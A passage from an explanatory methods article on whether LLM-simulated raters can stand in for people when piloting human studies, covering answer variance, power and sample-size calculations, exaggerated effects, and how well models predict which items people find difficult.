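*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to preference labelling. It uses ratings from 321 Japanese high-school students, who read AI-written feedback on their answers to biology questions and scored it on three-point scales for qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness. The study then tested how well six models could reproduce the ratings.

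With no examples of a student's ratings in the prompt (zero-shot), many models' ratings had a correlation of around 0.1 with individual students' ratings. Adding six of the same student's evaluations of feedback on other questions (few-shot) raised the correlation for every model. The highest was 0.479, for Gemini 3.5 Flash when the prompt also included the student's answers to a personality questionnaire.

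The 0.479 and the twins' 0.20 measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Peng and colleagues calculated a correlation across people for each outcome separately. Furuhashi and colleagues pooled all students, pieces of feedback and criteria, so a model could also score well by recognising which feedback most students liked. Few-shot prompting also requires ratings from the people the model will imitate, which a team piloting before recruitment doesn't have.

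Models did better at ranking types of feedback by their average ratings. Without a persona, GPT-5 reached a rank correlation of 0.64 with the students as a group. Adding personality profiles had erratic effects, raising the correlation from 0.43 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowering it from 0.53 to 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the same test without personas, the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had the lowest average error of the six but a rank correlation of only 0.06. In a further analysis, the smaller models tended to give middling ratings. A model that always stays near the middle of a three-point scale is never far wrong, even if it rates good and bad feedback alike. A low average error is therefore poor evidence that simulated raters behave like people.

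### Too alike within groups, too different between them

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026), a report from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. The project's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), adds that the synthetic surveys used digital twins and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

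Simulated answers can at once vary too little among people with the same profile and too much between people with different profiles. Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured both in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as those respondents. Then they calculated how well the attributes predicted the human and the simulated answers.

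The table sets the total variance of the human answers to 1. The persona figures come from Suchecki and Florès. The totals for the two models are rough because they come from dividing each model's persona figure by the share of its variance that the persona explained.

| Variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
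| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The standard deviation of Gemini's answers is about 94 percent of the human value, so a team that checked only that figure would see little difference in spread. But the persona accounts for about three times as much variance in Gemini's answers as it does among people, and the differences between people with similar profiles have mostly disappeared. Running the same persona repeatedly doesn't restore them, since it added variation worth only 12 percent of what the persona leaves unexplained among people.

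The models also relied on few attributes. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. When the researchers withheld the most influential attribute, the second-ranked one became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions.

Suppose half of the personas in the critique study are confident with technology and half are not. If every confident persona scores 74 percent and every unconfident one scores 46, the standard deviation is 14 points, as in the pilot, but scores don't vary within either group. The researchers might conclude that confidence with technology almost determines accuracy, and screen their human raters for it. Among people, the gap between the groups might be a few points, with a wide range of scores in both.

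### When low variance is an advantage

Sometimes a team wants a group's average opinion and doesn't care how individuals differ. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Fallback to Frontline*, using 120 online comments, each judged toxic or not by at least 50 people from the relevant group. They asked models and other people to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic, a task they call perspective-taking.

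A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own judgements. To explain why, Amin and colleagues split the expected squared error of an average of *k* estimates into three parts:

bias² + *cV* + (1 − *c*)*V* ÷ *k*

Here *V* is the variance of one estimate around its own average, and *c* is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Asking more people shrinks only the last part, so the bias and any error the estimators share remain.

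A randomly chosen group member's answer is an unbiased estimate of the share of the group that would say yes, but its variance is very high because it counts as either 0 or 100 percent. The model's estimate is biased but varies little, so it is more accurate than the average of a few human labels but not of many. The average of a few labels is easy to improve on. For a comment that 60 percent of a group finds toxic, the average of four labels is typically off by about 24 percentage points.

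Sampling the same model repeatedly helped only modestly, because its answers hardly differed. Letting models reason first could make their estimates worse, because the models drifted from estimating what the group would say towards applying a rubric for toxicity. Amin and colleagues expect that people will still be needed for very specific or rare groups, because models have seen less text about them.

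Researchers can use this advantage in a pilot by asking for a group average directly. Ten near-identical estimates make the average look dependable, but they don't show how far apart ten human raters would be.

### Why simulated answers vary too little

The best-tested explanation is post-training. A base model learns to continue text by many different writers. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer (preference optimisation). A good assistant gives the best answer every time it gets the same question, whereas answers from a sample of people should vary.

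In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared assistants with the base models behind them. When given the same persona and question repeatedly, an assistant repeated the same answer on more than half of the items in a public-opinion benchmark. Assistants did worse than their base models in every model family the team could compare, and the gap grew with each stage of post-training. Further training on ordinary text did not change the problem, so extra training in general is not the cause.

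The model still contained information about how human answers vary. When Jang and colleagues asked for the whole distribution of answers in one call, the error against human survey data was less than half of what it was when they added up the answers of individual personas. A pilot team that needs the likely split between two answers may do better to ask the model for percentages than to simulate 100 raters.

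The training stage at which answers narrow differs between model families. Researchers often blame preference optimisation for the narrowing, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism from earlier work: people who label preferences tend to favour conventional wording, even when choosing between equally correct answers, and models trained on their choices inherit this bias. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found a different pattern when it followed the open Tulu models through training, using questions from the World Values Survey. The base model's answers spread 1.22 times as widely as people's. Supervised fine-tuning removed about half of that spread, and preference optimisation restored a little.

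Post-training therefore has good experimental support as a cause of narrow answers, but the role of preference training is less settled. Suchecki and Florès say their results do not establish preference training as the cause of the narrow answers from Gemini and GPT-5-mini. A base model would not be better for every item, either. In *SimBench* (2025), base models tended to be more accurate on questions where people disagreed, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agreed.

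Another explanation is statistical and would apply even to a model with perfect information about each group. The best prediction for one person, given a persona, is the average answer of people who fit it. If the persona explains 19 percent of the variance in answers, as in the European survey, the standard deviation of these predictions is only 44 percent of that of the answers themselves. A model that gives the most likely answer will therefore produce answers that vary less than people's do.

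Common accuracy scores can favor simulations whose answers vary too little. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, always choosing the most common answer to each question was right 52.6 percent of the time, the same as GPT-4o. Choosing the most common answer in each country was right 63.2 percent of the time, even though it gave everyone in a country the same answer to a given question. A team that picks the simulation with the highest accuracy may therefore pick the one with the least realistic spread.

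Personas may also lack the relevant facts. Ahn and colleagues found that the model explained 0.1 percent of the differences between people when given an empty persona, 2.2 percent when given demographics and 4.4 percent when given a full record. A simple regression on the same records explained 9 percent, so the records held useful information that the model missed, though the regression had the advantage of being trained on other people's answers to each question.

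### When simulated answers vary too much

Simulated answers often vary less than human answers, but not always. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are too diverse on some datasets, and the Tulu base model is a clear example. In a pilot, too wide a spread would make a team recruit more raters than it needs, which wastes money but does less damage than recruiting too few.

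In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), the models treated unpopular options as more attractive than people did, so their choices were spread too evenly across the options. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 made no significant difference. With another type of persona, the models instead chose fewer different options, an average of 1.82 rather than 2.59, and their answers differed significantly from people's in 91 percent of the tasks.

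## What happens to the sample size when it is calculated from simulated raters?

If the researchers in the critique study take both the gain and the spread of scores from their simulated pilot, they will recruit 49 raters per group when they need 393. Their study will have only about a 17 percent chance of detecting the real gain of 4 points. If it does detect the gain, the estimate will be about 10 points on average.

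### How the two errors multiply

For a comparison of two equally large groups with a target power of 80 percent, the standard formula is:

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The formula is based on the standard error, roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For the difference between two group averages, the standard error is SD × √(2 ÷ n), so it shrinks as the team adds raters. A difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the study were repeated many times, the observed differences would form a bell curve centred on the true difference, and 80 percent of them would lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. The study therefore has 80 percent power when the true difference equals 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors. Solving this equation for n gives the formula.

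The first part, 2(1.96 + 0.84)², is about 15.7. For people, the standard deviation is 20 points and the gain is 4 points, so the team needs 15.7 × 400 ÷ 16, or 393 raters per group after rounding up.

The sample size formula squares both the gain and the standard deviation. If a pilot estimates the gain at twice its true value, the calculated sample size falls to a quarter of what it should be. If it estimates the standard deviation at 70 percent of its true value, the sample size falls to 49 percent. Both errors together reduce it to about 12 percent.

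The table shows what happens when the team takes one or both numbers from the simulation and then runs the study with real people. All figures use the normal approximation, which is close enough for groups of this size.

| Numbers used in the plan | Raters per group | Real power | Smallest significant gain | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain (4), true SD (20) | 393 | 80% | 2.8 points | 4.5 points |
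| True gain (4), simulated SD (14) | 193 | 50% | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Simulated gain (8), true SD (20) | 99 | 29% | 5.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Simulated gain (8), simulated SD (14) | 49 | 17% | 7.9 points | 10.1 points |

Correcting only the standard deviation would therefore not rescue the study, since the inflated gain alone brings the power down to 29 percent.

The invented numbers are similar to those in real studies. Cui and colleagues' simulated effects were two to three times the human ones on a standardised scale. A study sized from those simulated effects would have between a quarter and a ninth of the people it needs. The true effect in the critique study, a Cohen's d of 0.20, is also ordinary. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results*, collected 410 standardised effects from experiments in four leading political science journals.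 Most were between 0.1 and 0.4, with a median of about 0.18 for survey experiments. The true effects are probably smaller because journals tend to publish striking results.

Simulations that understate effects cause the opposite problem. The headline predictions in the Spotify paper recovered 39 percent of the real effect. A team that planned for an effect that small would calculate a sample more than six times as large as it needed, and would probably conclude that it couldn't afford the study.

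### Why significant results exaggerate the gain

With 49 raters per group, the standard error is about 4 points, as large as the gain. A difference must reach 7.9 points to be significant, so the study can detect the gain only if it overestimates it. If 100 teams ran this study, about 17 would get a significant result, and the gains they reported would average about 10 points.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M (magnitude) error. They define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. The ratio is about 2.5 in the 49-rater study, but only 1.12 at 80 percent power. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes noticeable when power is below 50 percent. They also calculate how often a significant result has the wrong sign, which they call a Type S error. This error is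 mainly a danger when power is below 10 percent, and it would affect about 1 in 100 significant results in the 49-rater study.

In this example, the exaggeration would also make the simulated pilot look accurate. The pilot predicted a gain of 8 points, and a gain smaller than 7.9 can't be statistically significant in the human study. A team that finds a gain of 9 points might reasonably think the human study has confirmed the simulation, and trust it more next time.

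The other 83 teams would learn very little. If one of them observed a 4-point difference, its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true gains reasonably compatible with its data, would run from about −4 to 12. That range includes zero, the true gain and the simulated gain.

Even a study with thousands of participants can exaggerate a small enough effect. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 paper based on 2,972 survey respondents, in which 56 percent of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48 percent for other parents. The difference was statistically significant. Gelman and Carlin expected any real difference to be well under 1 percentage point, based on earlier research on birth ratios. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19 percent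 of the time.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the exaggeration ratio doesn't help researchers design a study properly or interpret its results, and recommends the critical effect size instead, which is the smallest effect that would be significant. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman has said he wouldn't use the method in practice. The dispute is about which number to report, and in the critique study both numbers lead to the same conclusion. If a team sees that it can only detect gains of 7.9 points or more, and believes that critiques add around 4, it can tell that its study is too small without calculating an exaggeration ratio.

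### More simulated raters shrink the error bar but not the bias

A team worried that its pilot is unreliable might generate more simulated raters. The table shows the 95 percent confidence interval for the simulated gain, assuming the estimate is 8 points each time.

| Simulated raters per group | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 points | 2.5 to 13.5 |
| 500 | 0.9 points | 6.3 to 9.7 |
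| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 7.5 to 8.5 |

The interval from simulated raters estimates the average the model would produce over unlimited runs, which includes the model's 4-point bias. With 50 simulated raters per group, the interval is wide enough to include the true gain of 4 points. With 500 per group it excludes the true gain, because the extra raters narrow the interval without reducing the bias. A cautious team that plans for the lower end of the interval is therefore safer with the smaller simulation.

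Hullman and colleagues similarly expect that, even with very many simulated trials, a model's ability to predict whether an effect is positive or negative will depend on how far the effect is from zero. They cite a study by Manning and colleagues that simulated four social situations, such as bargaining over a mug. The model predicted the right sign for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

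### More human raters can't make up for too few items

The 393 raters per group are enough to measure the gain on the 20 AI answers in the study. But the team presumably wants to know whether critiques help people check AI answers in general, and the 20 answers are only a sample. Hullman and colleagues trace this argument to Herbert Clark, who wrote in 1973 that researchers should treat the materials in an experiment as a sample, just as they do the participants.

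Suppose critiques raise accuracy by 4 points on average across all the answers the team cares about, but the gain varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 15 points. A critique might add 30 points when it exposes a wrong date, but reduce accuracy when it objects to something correct. The average gain on 20 randomly chosen items then has a standard error of 15 ÷ √20, or about 3.4 points, however many raters the team hires. In about 12 percent of such sets of 20, critiques would reduce accuracy on average, and adding raters would only make the estimate of that reduction more precise.

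The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors from sampling raters and sampling items. The table's values are for raters who each still judge only 20 items, drawn at random when the pool is larger. They leave out the small extra noise from some raters drawing harder items than others.

| Raters per group | Items in the pool | Error from raters | Error from items | Combined standard error |
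|---|---|---|---|---|
| 393 | 20 | 1.4 points | 3.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 786 | 20 | 1.0 points | 3.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 393 | 40 | 1.4 points | 2.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 393 | 200 | 1.4 points | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |

Using a pool of 200 items halves the error without making anyone's session longer, while doubling the number of raters hardly reduces it. In the first row, an analysis that allows for the sampling of items has about 20 percent power. With 200 items, the power rises to about 61 percent. Even with unlimited raters, the team would need about 111 items to reach 80 percent power.

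The persuasion study *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* used such a pool. People took a quiz while a human or a language model tried to talk them into the right or the wrong answer, and each person received 10 questions from a pool of 54. The results show how much an average gain can depend on the questions. When Claude argued for the right answer, people scored 12.2 points higher in accuracy than those who took the quiz alone. The gain rose to 15.3 points after the team excluded the 12 questions that more than 90 percent of people had answered correctly on their own.

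Simulated raters are a doubtful source for the 15-point figure, because a critique may help models and people on different items. Data from an earlier human study with many items would be better, if the team can find any. Otherwise, the team can spread the raters over as many items as it can prepare.

### A small human pilot measures the gain badly and the spread well

Piloting on people instead can produce a larger error than the simulation if the pilot is small. If the team recruits 20 raters per group, the standard error of the gain is 20 × √(2 ÷ 20), or about 6.3 points, which is larger than the simulation's 4-point bias. The human pilot would miss the true gain by more than 4 points about 53 percent of the time, and about 26 percent of the time it would suggest that critiques make people less accurate. The team would need 50 raters per group to bring the standard error down to 4 points.

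So in this example, the simulation estimates the gain better than a human pilot of 40 people. But the simulation's bias is known here only because the numbers are invented. A real team can calculate the uncertainty of a human pilot from the pilot's own data, and will see that it is huge. They can't tell from simulated data how much the model differs from people, so for all they know the bias could be 1 point or 10.

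The human pilot is much better for estimating the standard deviation. With 40 people in two groups and bell-shaped scores, the estimate is typically within about 11 percent of the true value, or between 17.7 and 22.3 points. With a gain of 4, these values give sample sizes of 308 and 488 per group, which are imperfect but usable. The simulated standard deviation of 14 gives 193 per group. Fewer than 1 in 100 human pilots of this size would give a standard deviation that low.

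The same 40 people give a much better estimate of the spread than of the gain because each person's distance from the group average directly measures the spread. The gain is only a fifth of the typical distance between one rater and the average, so a few unusually good raters in one group can hide or double it.

### The older case against planning from pilot effects

Researchers warned against taking effect sizes from small human pilots long before anyone simulated participants. Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues (2006) concluded in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* that this practice would most likely lead teams to abandon studies worth doing and make the remaining ones too small.

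Both outcomes appear in the critique study if the team pilots on 20 people per group, puts the observed gain into the formula, and can afford at most 200 raters per group. Assume for simplicity that the team knows the standard deviation. It goes ahead only if the pilot shows a gain of at least 5.6 points, because a smaller gain calls for more than 200 raters per group. The pilot shows a gain that large about 40 percent of the time, and the other 60 percent of the time the team drops a study of an aid that works. The studies that go ahead are all too small, because they need 393 raters per group and have at most 200. Half of them have 73 or fewer per group, which gives them a power of no more than 23 percent.

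A team that continues only when the required sample looks feasible is selecting pilots that overestimated the effect. Albers and Lakens (2018) call this follow-up bias in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*. In their simulations, main studies planned from small pilots had less power than intended, even without publication bias.

Liu and Yamamoto show that the sample size formula magnifies errors in the pilot's estimate of the effect, because it divides by the square of that estimate. In the critique study, a pilot gain of 12 points leads to 44 raters per group, and a pilot gain of 1 point leads to 6,280. Pilot estimates can fall arbitrarily close to zero, so the calculated sample size has no finite average. Liu and Yamamoto also prove that putting an unbiased estimate of the effect into the formula for power gives a biased estimate of power, and they found no standard correction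 that fixes this.

They are especially critical of teams that calculate a sample size only when the pilot looks promising but isn't significant, for example when the gain is between 1 and 2 standard errors. For a pilot with 20 people per group, that is a gain of 6.3 to 12.6 points, and the formula then gives between 40 and 157 raters per group. The team could have worked out this range before recruiting anyone, and it doesn't include the 393 raters the team needs.

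Liu and Yamamoto examined 580 political science studies preregistered in 2024 whose authors discussed their sample size. In 84 of them, the researchers based the expected effect on a pilot or an earlier study, and in another 246 they gave no source for their inputs.

Teams that pilot on the same language model may all overestimate the gain and run studies that are too small. Their pilots will also give similar results, which makes the mistake harder to notice. If they piloted on small groups of people instead, some would overestimate the gain and others would underestimate it, so their errors would partly cancel out across the field.

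### Where each number should come from

Neither kind of pilot estimates the gain reliably, so the usual advice is to choose the difference in the formula instead of estimating it. The team uses the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would matter for the decision the study serves. In *Pilot Studies*, the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH) recommends this for clinical trials and suggests asking patients, doctors and policymakers what difference would matter to them. It says researchers should use pilots to answer "Can I do this?" and the full trial to find out whether the treatment works.

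In the critique study, the smallest gain that would justify using critiques might depend on what they cost to produce. The team needs 698 raters per group if that gain is 3 points, and 252 if it is 5 points.

Gelman and Carlin object that the smallest important effect may still be larger than the true effect. With 252 raters per group and a true gain of 4 points, power is about 61 percent instead of 80 percent. A team that really has no use for a 4-point gain can accept this. But a team that chose 5 points because it could afford 252 raters is deceiving itself and risks an exaggerated result. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating the sample size from a range of realistic effects drawn from outside evidence such as earlier studies.

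The simulated gain can be one value in that range, but it is probably optimistic because models often overestimate effects. If the study has enough power only when the gain is 8 points, the team should assume that the study is too small.

The standard deviation should come from human raters. Liu and Yamamoto, who otherwise advise against basing power calculations on pilot data, consider typical pilots large enough to estimate it. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes replacing some human measurements with model estimates, but only for averages, and only after a team has calibrated the model on human data. It doesn't claim that the method captures how individual answers are distributed.

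A human pilot can also show how well raters do without help. Boston University's *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018) reports Kraemer's suggestion to plan the sample size using only the control group's results and add a meaningful effect to that baseline. In the critique study, the team would pilot only the condition without critiques. They could then use all 40 people to estimate unaided accuracy, and would not be tempted to calculate a gain from the pilot.

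### How the persuasion study did it

The persuasion study planned its sample size in much this way, using a baseline from its 35-person pilot and assumed effects. It assumed that persuasion by a language model would raise compliance by 10 points and persuasion by a human by 5. Compliance is how often people chose the answer that the persuader was arguing for.

The 1,000 simulated runs behind its power analysis were ordinary statistical simulations, in which a program generates random answers with set probabilities and no language model imitates a person. The team could therefore also test design choices, and it confirmed that increasing the number of questions per participant from 5 to 10 was an efficient way to gain power.

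In the simulations, reaching 90 percent power took 750 quiz takers and 300 human persuaders. Since 40 percent of quiz takers would face a model and 40 percent a human, each of these two main groups would have about 300 people. For 90 percent power, the simple formula uses 1.28 instead of 0.84. With the assumed standardised effect of about 0.27, it gives nearly the same answer, 289 people per group.

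An assumed difference of 5 points and a standardised effect of 0.27 imply a planned standard deviation of about 18.5 points. The standard deviations in the experiment were slightly higher, at 20.2 points for people facing Claude and 19.4 for people facing a human. The observed difference in compliance was 7.6 points, about 50% larger than the team had assumed.

The pilot was too small to estimate that difference reliably. Even if all 35 participants had been quiz takers, split across conditions as in the final experiment, only about 14 would have faced each kind of persuader. The standard error would have been at least 7.5 points, roughly the size of the effect.

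If the team had known the true difference, it could have reached 90 percent power with about 143 people per group, less than half as many. But the larger sample allowed the team to detect a smaller effect. When persuaders argued for the correct answer, people complied more often with Claude than with a human, by 3.5 percentage points. This difference was significant, but the same difference would not have been with 143 people per group.

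## Does choosing tasks with simulated raters give people tasks of the wrong difficulty?

Language models and people often find different items hard. If a team chooses its items by how simulated raters do on them, many will be too easy or too hard for people, and the study will need more raters to detect the same benefit from the aid. The aid may also work unusually well or badly on the chosen items, which is harder to notice because nothing in the human data will look wrong.

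### Why difficulty matters

An AI critique can't raise raters' accuracy on items they all get right without it, or on items so hard that they get them wrong even with it.

Test designers describe this with item response theory, which places people's ability and items' difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

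A rater whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right half the time. If a critique has the same effect as raising a rater's ability by 0.5, the gain in accuracy depends heavily on the item.

| Item | Without critique | With critique | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units too easy | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| Matched to the rater | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| 3 units too hard | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

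The Rasch model does not account for guessing. Raters who mark answers right or wrong would score closer to 50 percent than 5 percent on the hardest items, unless a convincing error fools most of them.

Suppose that 10 of the 20 items in the critique study are so easy that every rater gets them right. Critiques still add 4 points on the other 10 items, so the average gain over all 20 is only 2 points. But because every rater scores the same on the easy items, the spread of total scores also shrinks, and the study loses less power than the halved gain suggests. It is effectively a 10-item study, and luck averages out less over 10 items than over 20, which raises the variance on the useful items from 400 to about 520. The team therefore needs 510 raters per group instead of 393, and each rater spends half the session on items that add no information.

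Preference labelling has no right answers, but a similar problem arises when nearly all raters prefer the same response in a pair, because an aid then has little room to change their choices. Simulated raters are a poor guide to which pairs these are, since Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that synthetic survey respondents made some answers look nearly universal. A team that drops every pair on which its simulated raters agree could lose many pairs that divide people.

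### How closely do models and people agree on difficulty?

Most of the evidence comes from exams, because testing organisations record how often real candidates get each question wrong. Answering an exam question differs from checking an AI's answer, but both depend on what the person knows.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared how difficult exam questions were for 21 models and for real candidates. They used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 793 on English reading comprehension, and more than 2,700 from the SAT, a US college admission test. They estimated each question's difficulty for the models by fitting a Rasch model to the models' right and wrong answers. The rank correlation between model and human difficulties was 0.13 for the medical questions, about 0.3 for English comprehension and for SAT reading and writing, and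 0.39 for SAT maths.

The team also showed each model the questions with their correct answers and asked how hard students would find them. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty across all models and exams. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The predictions also fell in too narrow a range and underestimated how hard the questions were. The models agreed with one another more than with people, so agreement among several models is weaker evidence of human difficulty than it may seem.

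Newer models and better methods raise these figures only a little. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had thirteen models answer the same 667 medical questions and 528 from an exam for physician assistants. They recorded whether each answer was right and how much probability the model gave to the correct option. For the best model on each exam, this probability correlated with human difficulty at 0.33 on the first exam and 0.39 on the second, compared with 0.27 on both for right or wrong answers.

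Asking a model which of two questions candidates would find harder worked better still. Each question was in at least 40 comparisons, which the team combined into a single ranking. The best model's ranking correlated with human difficulty at 0.42 and 0.44. When Xiong and colleagues combined several of these signals with simple features such as question length, the best correlations on questions set aside for testing were 0.45 and 0.49. A single difficulty rating from Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, did equally well.

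The most encouraging results come from school maths. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated classrooms of 300 students answering 631 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a representative sample of US students. Each simulated student had a grade, a first name and one of four skill levels, with a description of what students at that level can do. The share of simulated students who answered each question correctly correlated with the real share at between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the model and the grade.

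Averaging three models raised the correlation to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Acquaye and colleagues chose the three models that had performed best on these questions. A team piloting before it has human data can't make that choice. Averaging all ten models still gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74.

When Acquaye and colleagues simply asked the models what percentage of students would get each question right, the correlations were close to zero. GPT-4o's correlation was at most 0.15, although its difficulty ratings correlated at 0.55 with human difficulty on the SAT maths questions in the study by Li and colleagues. A method's success on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even within maths.

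The difficulty of medical questions may be especially hard to judge because of how people write them. Xiong and colleagues point out that, under exam guidelines, question writers should avoid padding, misleading details and long-winded options, which removes many of the surface features that might reveal a hard question. AI answers in a feedback study may resemble these medical questions more than school maths, since a false sentence from a good model usually reads as smoothly as a true one. If so, it is safer to assume a correlation below 0.5.

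### What screening achieves at these correlations

Suppose a team has 200 candidate AI answers and wants to avoid those that are too easy or too hard for people, so it keeps the 20 whose difficulty for simulated raters is closest to average. If difficulty for people and difficulty for simulated raters both follow a bell curve and have correlation r, the spread of human difficulty among the chosen answers is √(1 − r²) times the original spread. The last column of the table gives the number of answers whose human difficulty is more than one standard deviation from the average.

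| Correlation | Spread of human difficulty that remains | Chosen items that are too easy or too hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 100% | 6 of 20 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 6 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 5 of 20 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 2 of 20 |

Screening replaces only about one bad item in 20 at a correlation of 0.5, which is slightly higher than the best result on the medical exams, but it replaces most bad items at a correlation of 0.8.

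Dropping items that are easy for the models can be just as ineffective. In Li and colleagues' data, at least 90 percent of the models answered correctly on 76 percent of the medical questions. The same was true of 70 percent of the questions in the hardest third for people. Dropping every question that nearly all models could solve would remove three quarters of the pool and raise the proportion of questions that people find hard only from 33 to about 40 percent. For SAT maths, the same rule would discard 55 percent of the questions and raise the proportion to about half.

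A correlation also doesn't show whether items are harder overall for people than for simulated raters. Suppose simulated raters rank the items exactly as people would, but score 3 units higher in ability on the Rasch scale. Ignoring guessing, people would get an item right about 5 percent of the time if the simulated raters got it right half the time. A team that chose items of middling difficulty for the simulated raters would give people items that were almost all too hard, despite the perfect correlation.

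### Why a capable model doesn't make a person's mistakes

Researchers noticed early that simulated people know too much. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) used language models to simulate crowds estimating quantities. Individual guesses in a real crowd vary widely, even when the average is accurate. In a 1907 example, the median of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was only 9 pounds off, but the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds.

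By contrast, most of the participants simulated with one of the models gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions. Most people simulated with the newer models correctly gave the melting point of aluminium as 660 degrees Celsius. Aher and colleagues called this hyper-accuracy distortion. They didn't find it in older models and suspected that training models to be more truthful caused it. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long a drive to the moon would take. The child counts on her fingers and toes and arrives at 3,982 hours, which is correct for the distance and speed given.

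The same paper suggested that simulations could help researchers design costly human studies. Its results show why using them to choose items is risky. Researchers who screened the ten questions with the simulated crowd would discard them all as too easy.

When Li and colleagues asked models to take the exams as weak, average or strong students, accuracy typically changed by less than 1 percentage point. GPT-4o scored 95.2 percent on the medical questions with no role and 96.0 percent as a weak student. The prompts included little detail about what a weak student is like, so fuller descriptions might work better. When Acquaye and colleagues described skill levels in more detail, the more advanced simulated students got more questions right.

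A model that doesn't know the answer to a question has less knowledge to suppress when it simulates a student. In the maths study, Llama 3.3 70B answered 92 percent of the questions correctly by itself but was relatively poor at simulating students. The much smaller Gemma 2 9B answered 72 percent correctly, and its simulations reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74 with the real results. A team may therefore get better difficulty estimates from a weak model than from the strongest one it can afford, at least on tasks the weak model can partly do.

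Simulated raters can get as many questions wrong as people do but make different mistakes. Acquaye and colleagues checked whether the most popular wrong answer among simulated students was also the most popular among real ones. The two matched on only 31 to 47 percent of the questions, compared with the 20 to 25 percent expected by chance. This matters for a study of critiques because a critique helps by correcting a particular misunderstanding. If real raters accept a false claim because they confuse two similar drugs, a simulated rater that rejects the claim for some other reason won't show whether the critique clears up the confusion.

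Human feedback studies also often take questions from public benchmarks, whose answers are likely to be in a model's training data, while human raters are seeing the questions for the first time. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), small changes to the wording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research made models' ratings significantly less similar to people's, though the size of the drop varied between models. So a model that matches people well on published items may match them less well on new items written for a study.

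The maths questions and their results are public too. Acquaye and colleagues argue that the models hadn't memorised the results, because if they had, asking them directly for the percentages would have worked. This is a reasonable argument against simple recall, but it can't rule out subtler effects of having seen the questions.

Fatigue can also make a task harder for people than for simulated raters. A simulated rater that answers each item in a separate call reads the twentieth item as thoroughly as the first, but a person near the end of a long session may skim. An error in the ninth paragraph of an AI answer could therefore be hard for people to find mainly because of where it is, and easy for a model that processes the whole text. Researchers can tell the model in the prompt that it is tired and in a hurry, but it then has to predict which errors a tired person would miss.

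### A valid result about an unrepresentative set of items

Items of the wrong difficulty make a study less sensitive, but they don't necessarily bias it. A more serious problem arises when the team selects the items on which its simulated pilot showed the largest gains.

Suppose the true gain from critiques averages 4 points across the 200 candidate items, with a standard deviation of 15. In the simulation, the gain averages 8 points, with the same standard deviation. The team keeps the 20 items with the largest simulated gains. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the simulated gain on these items averages about 34 points.

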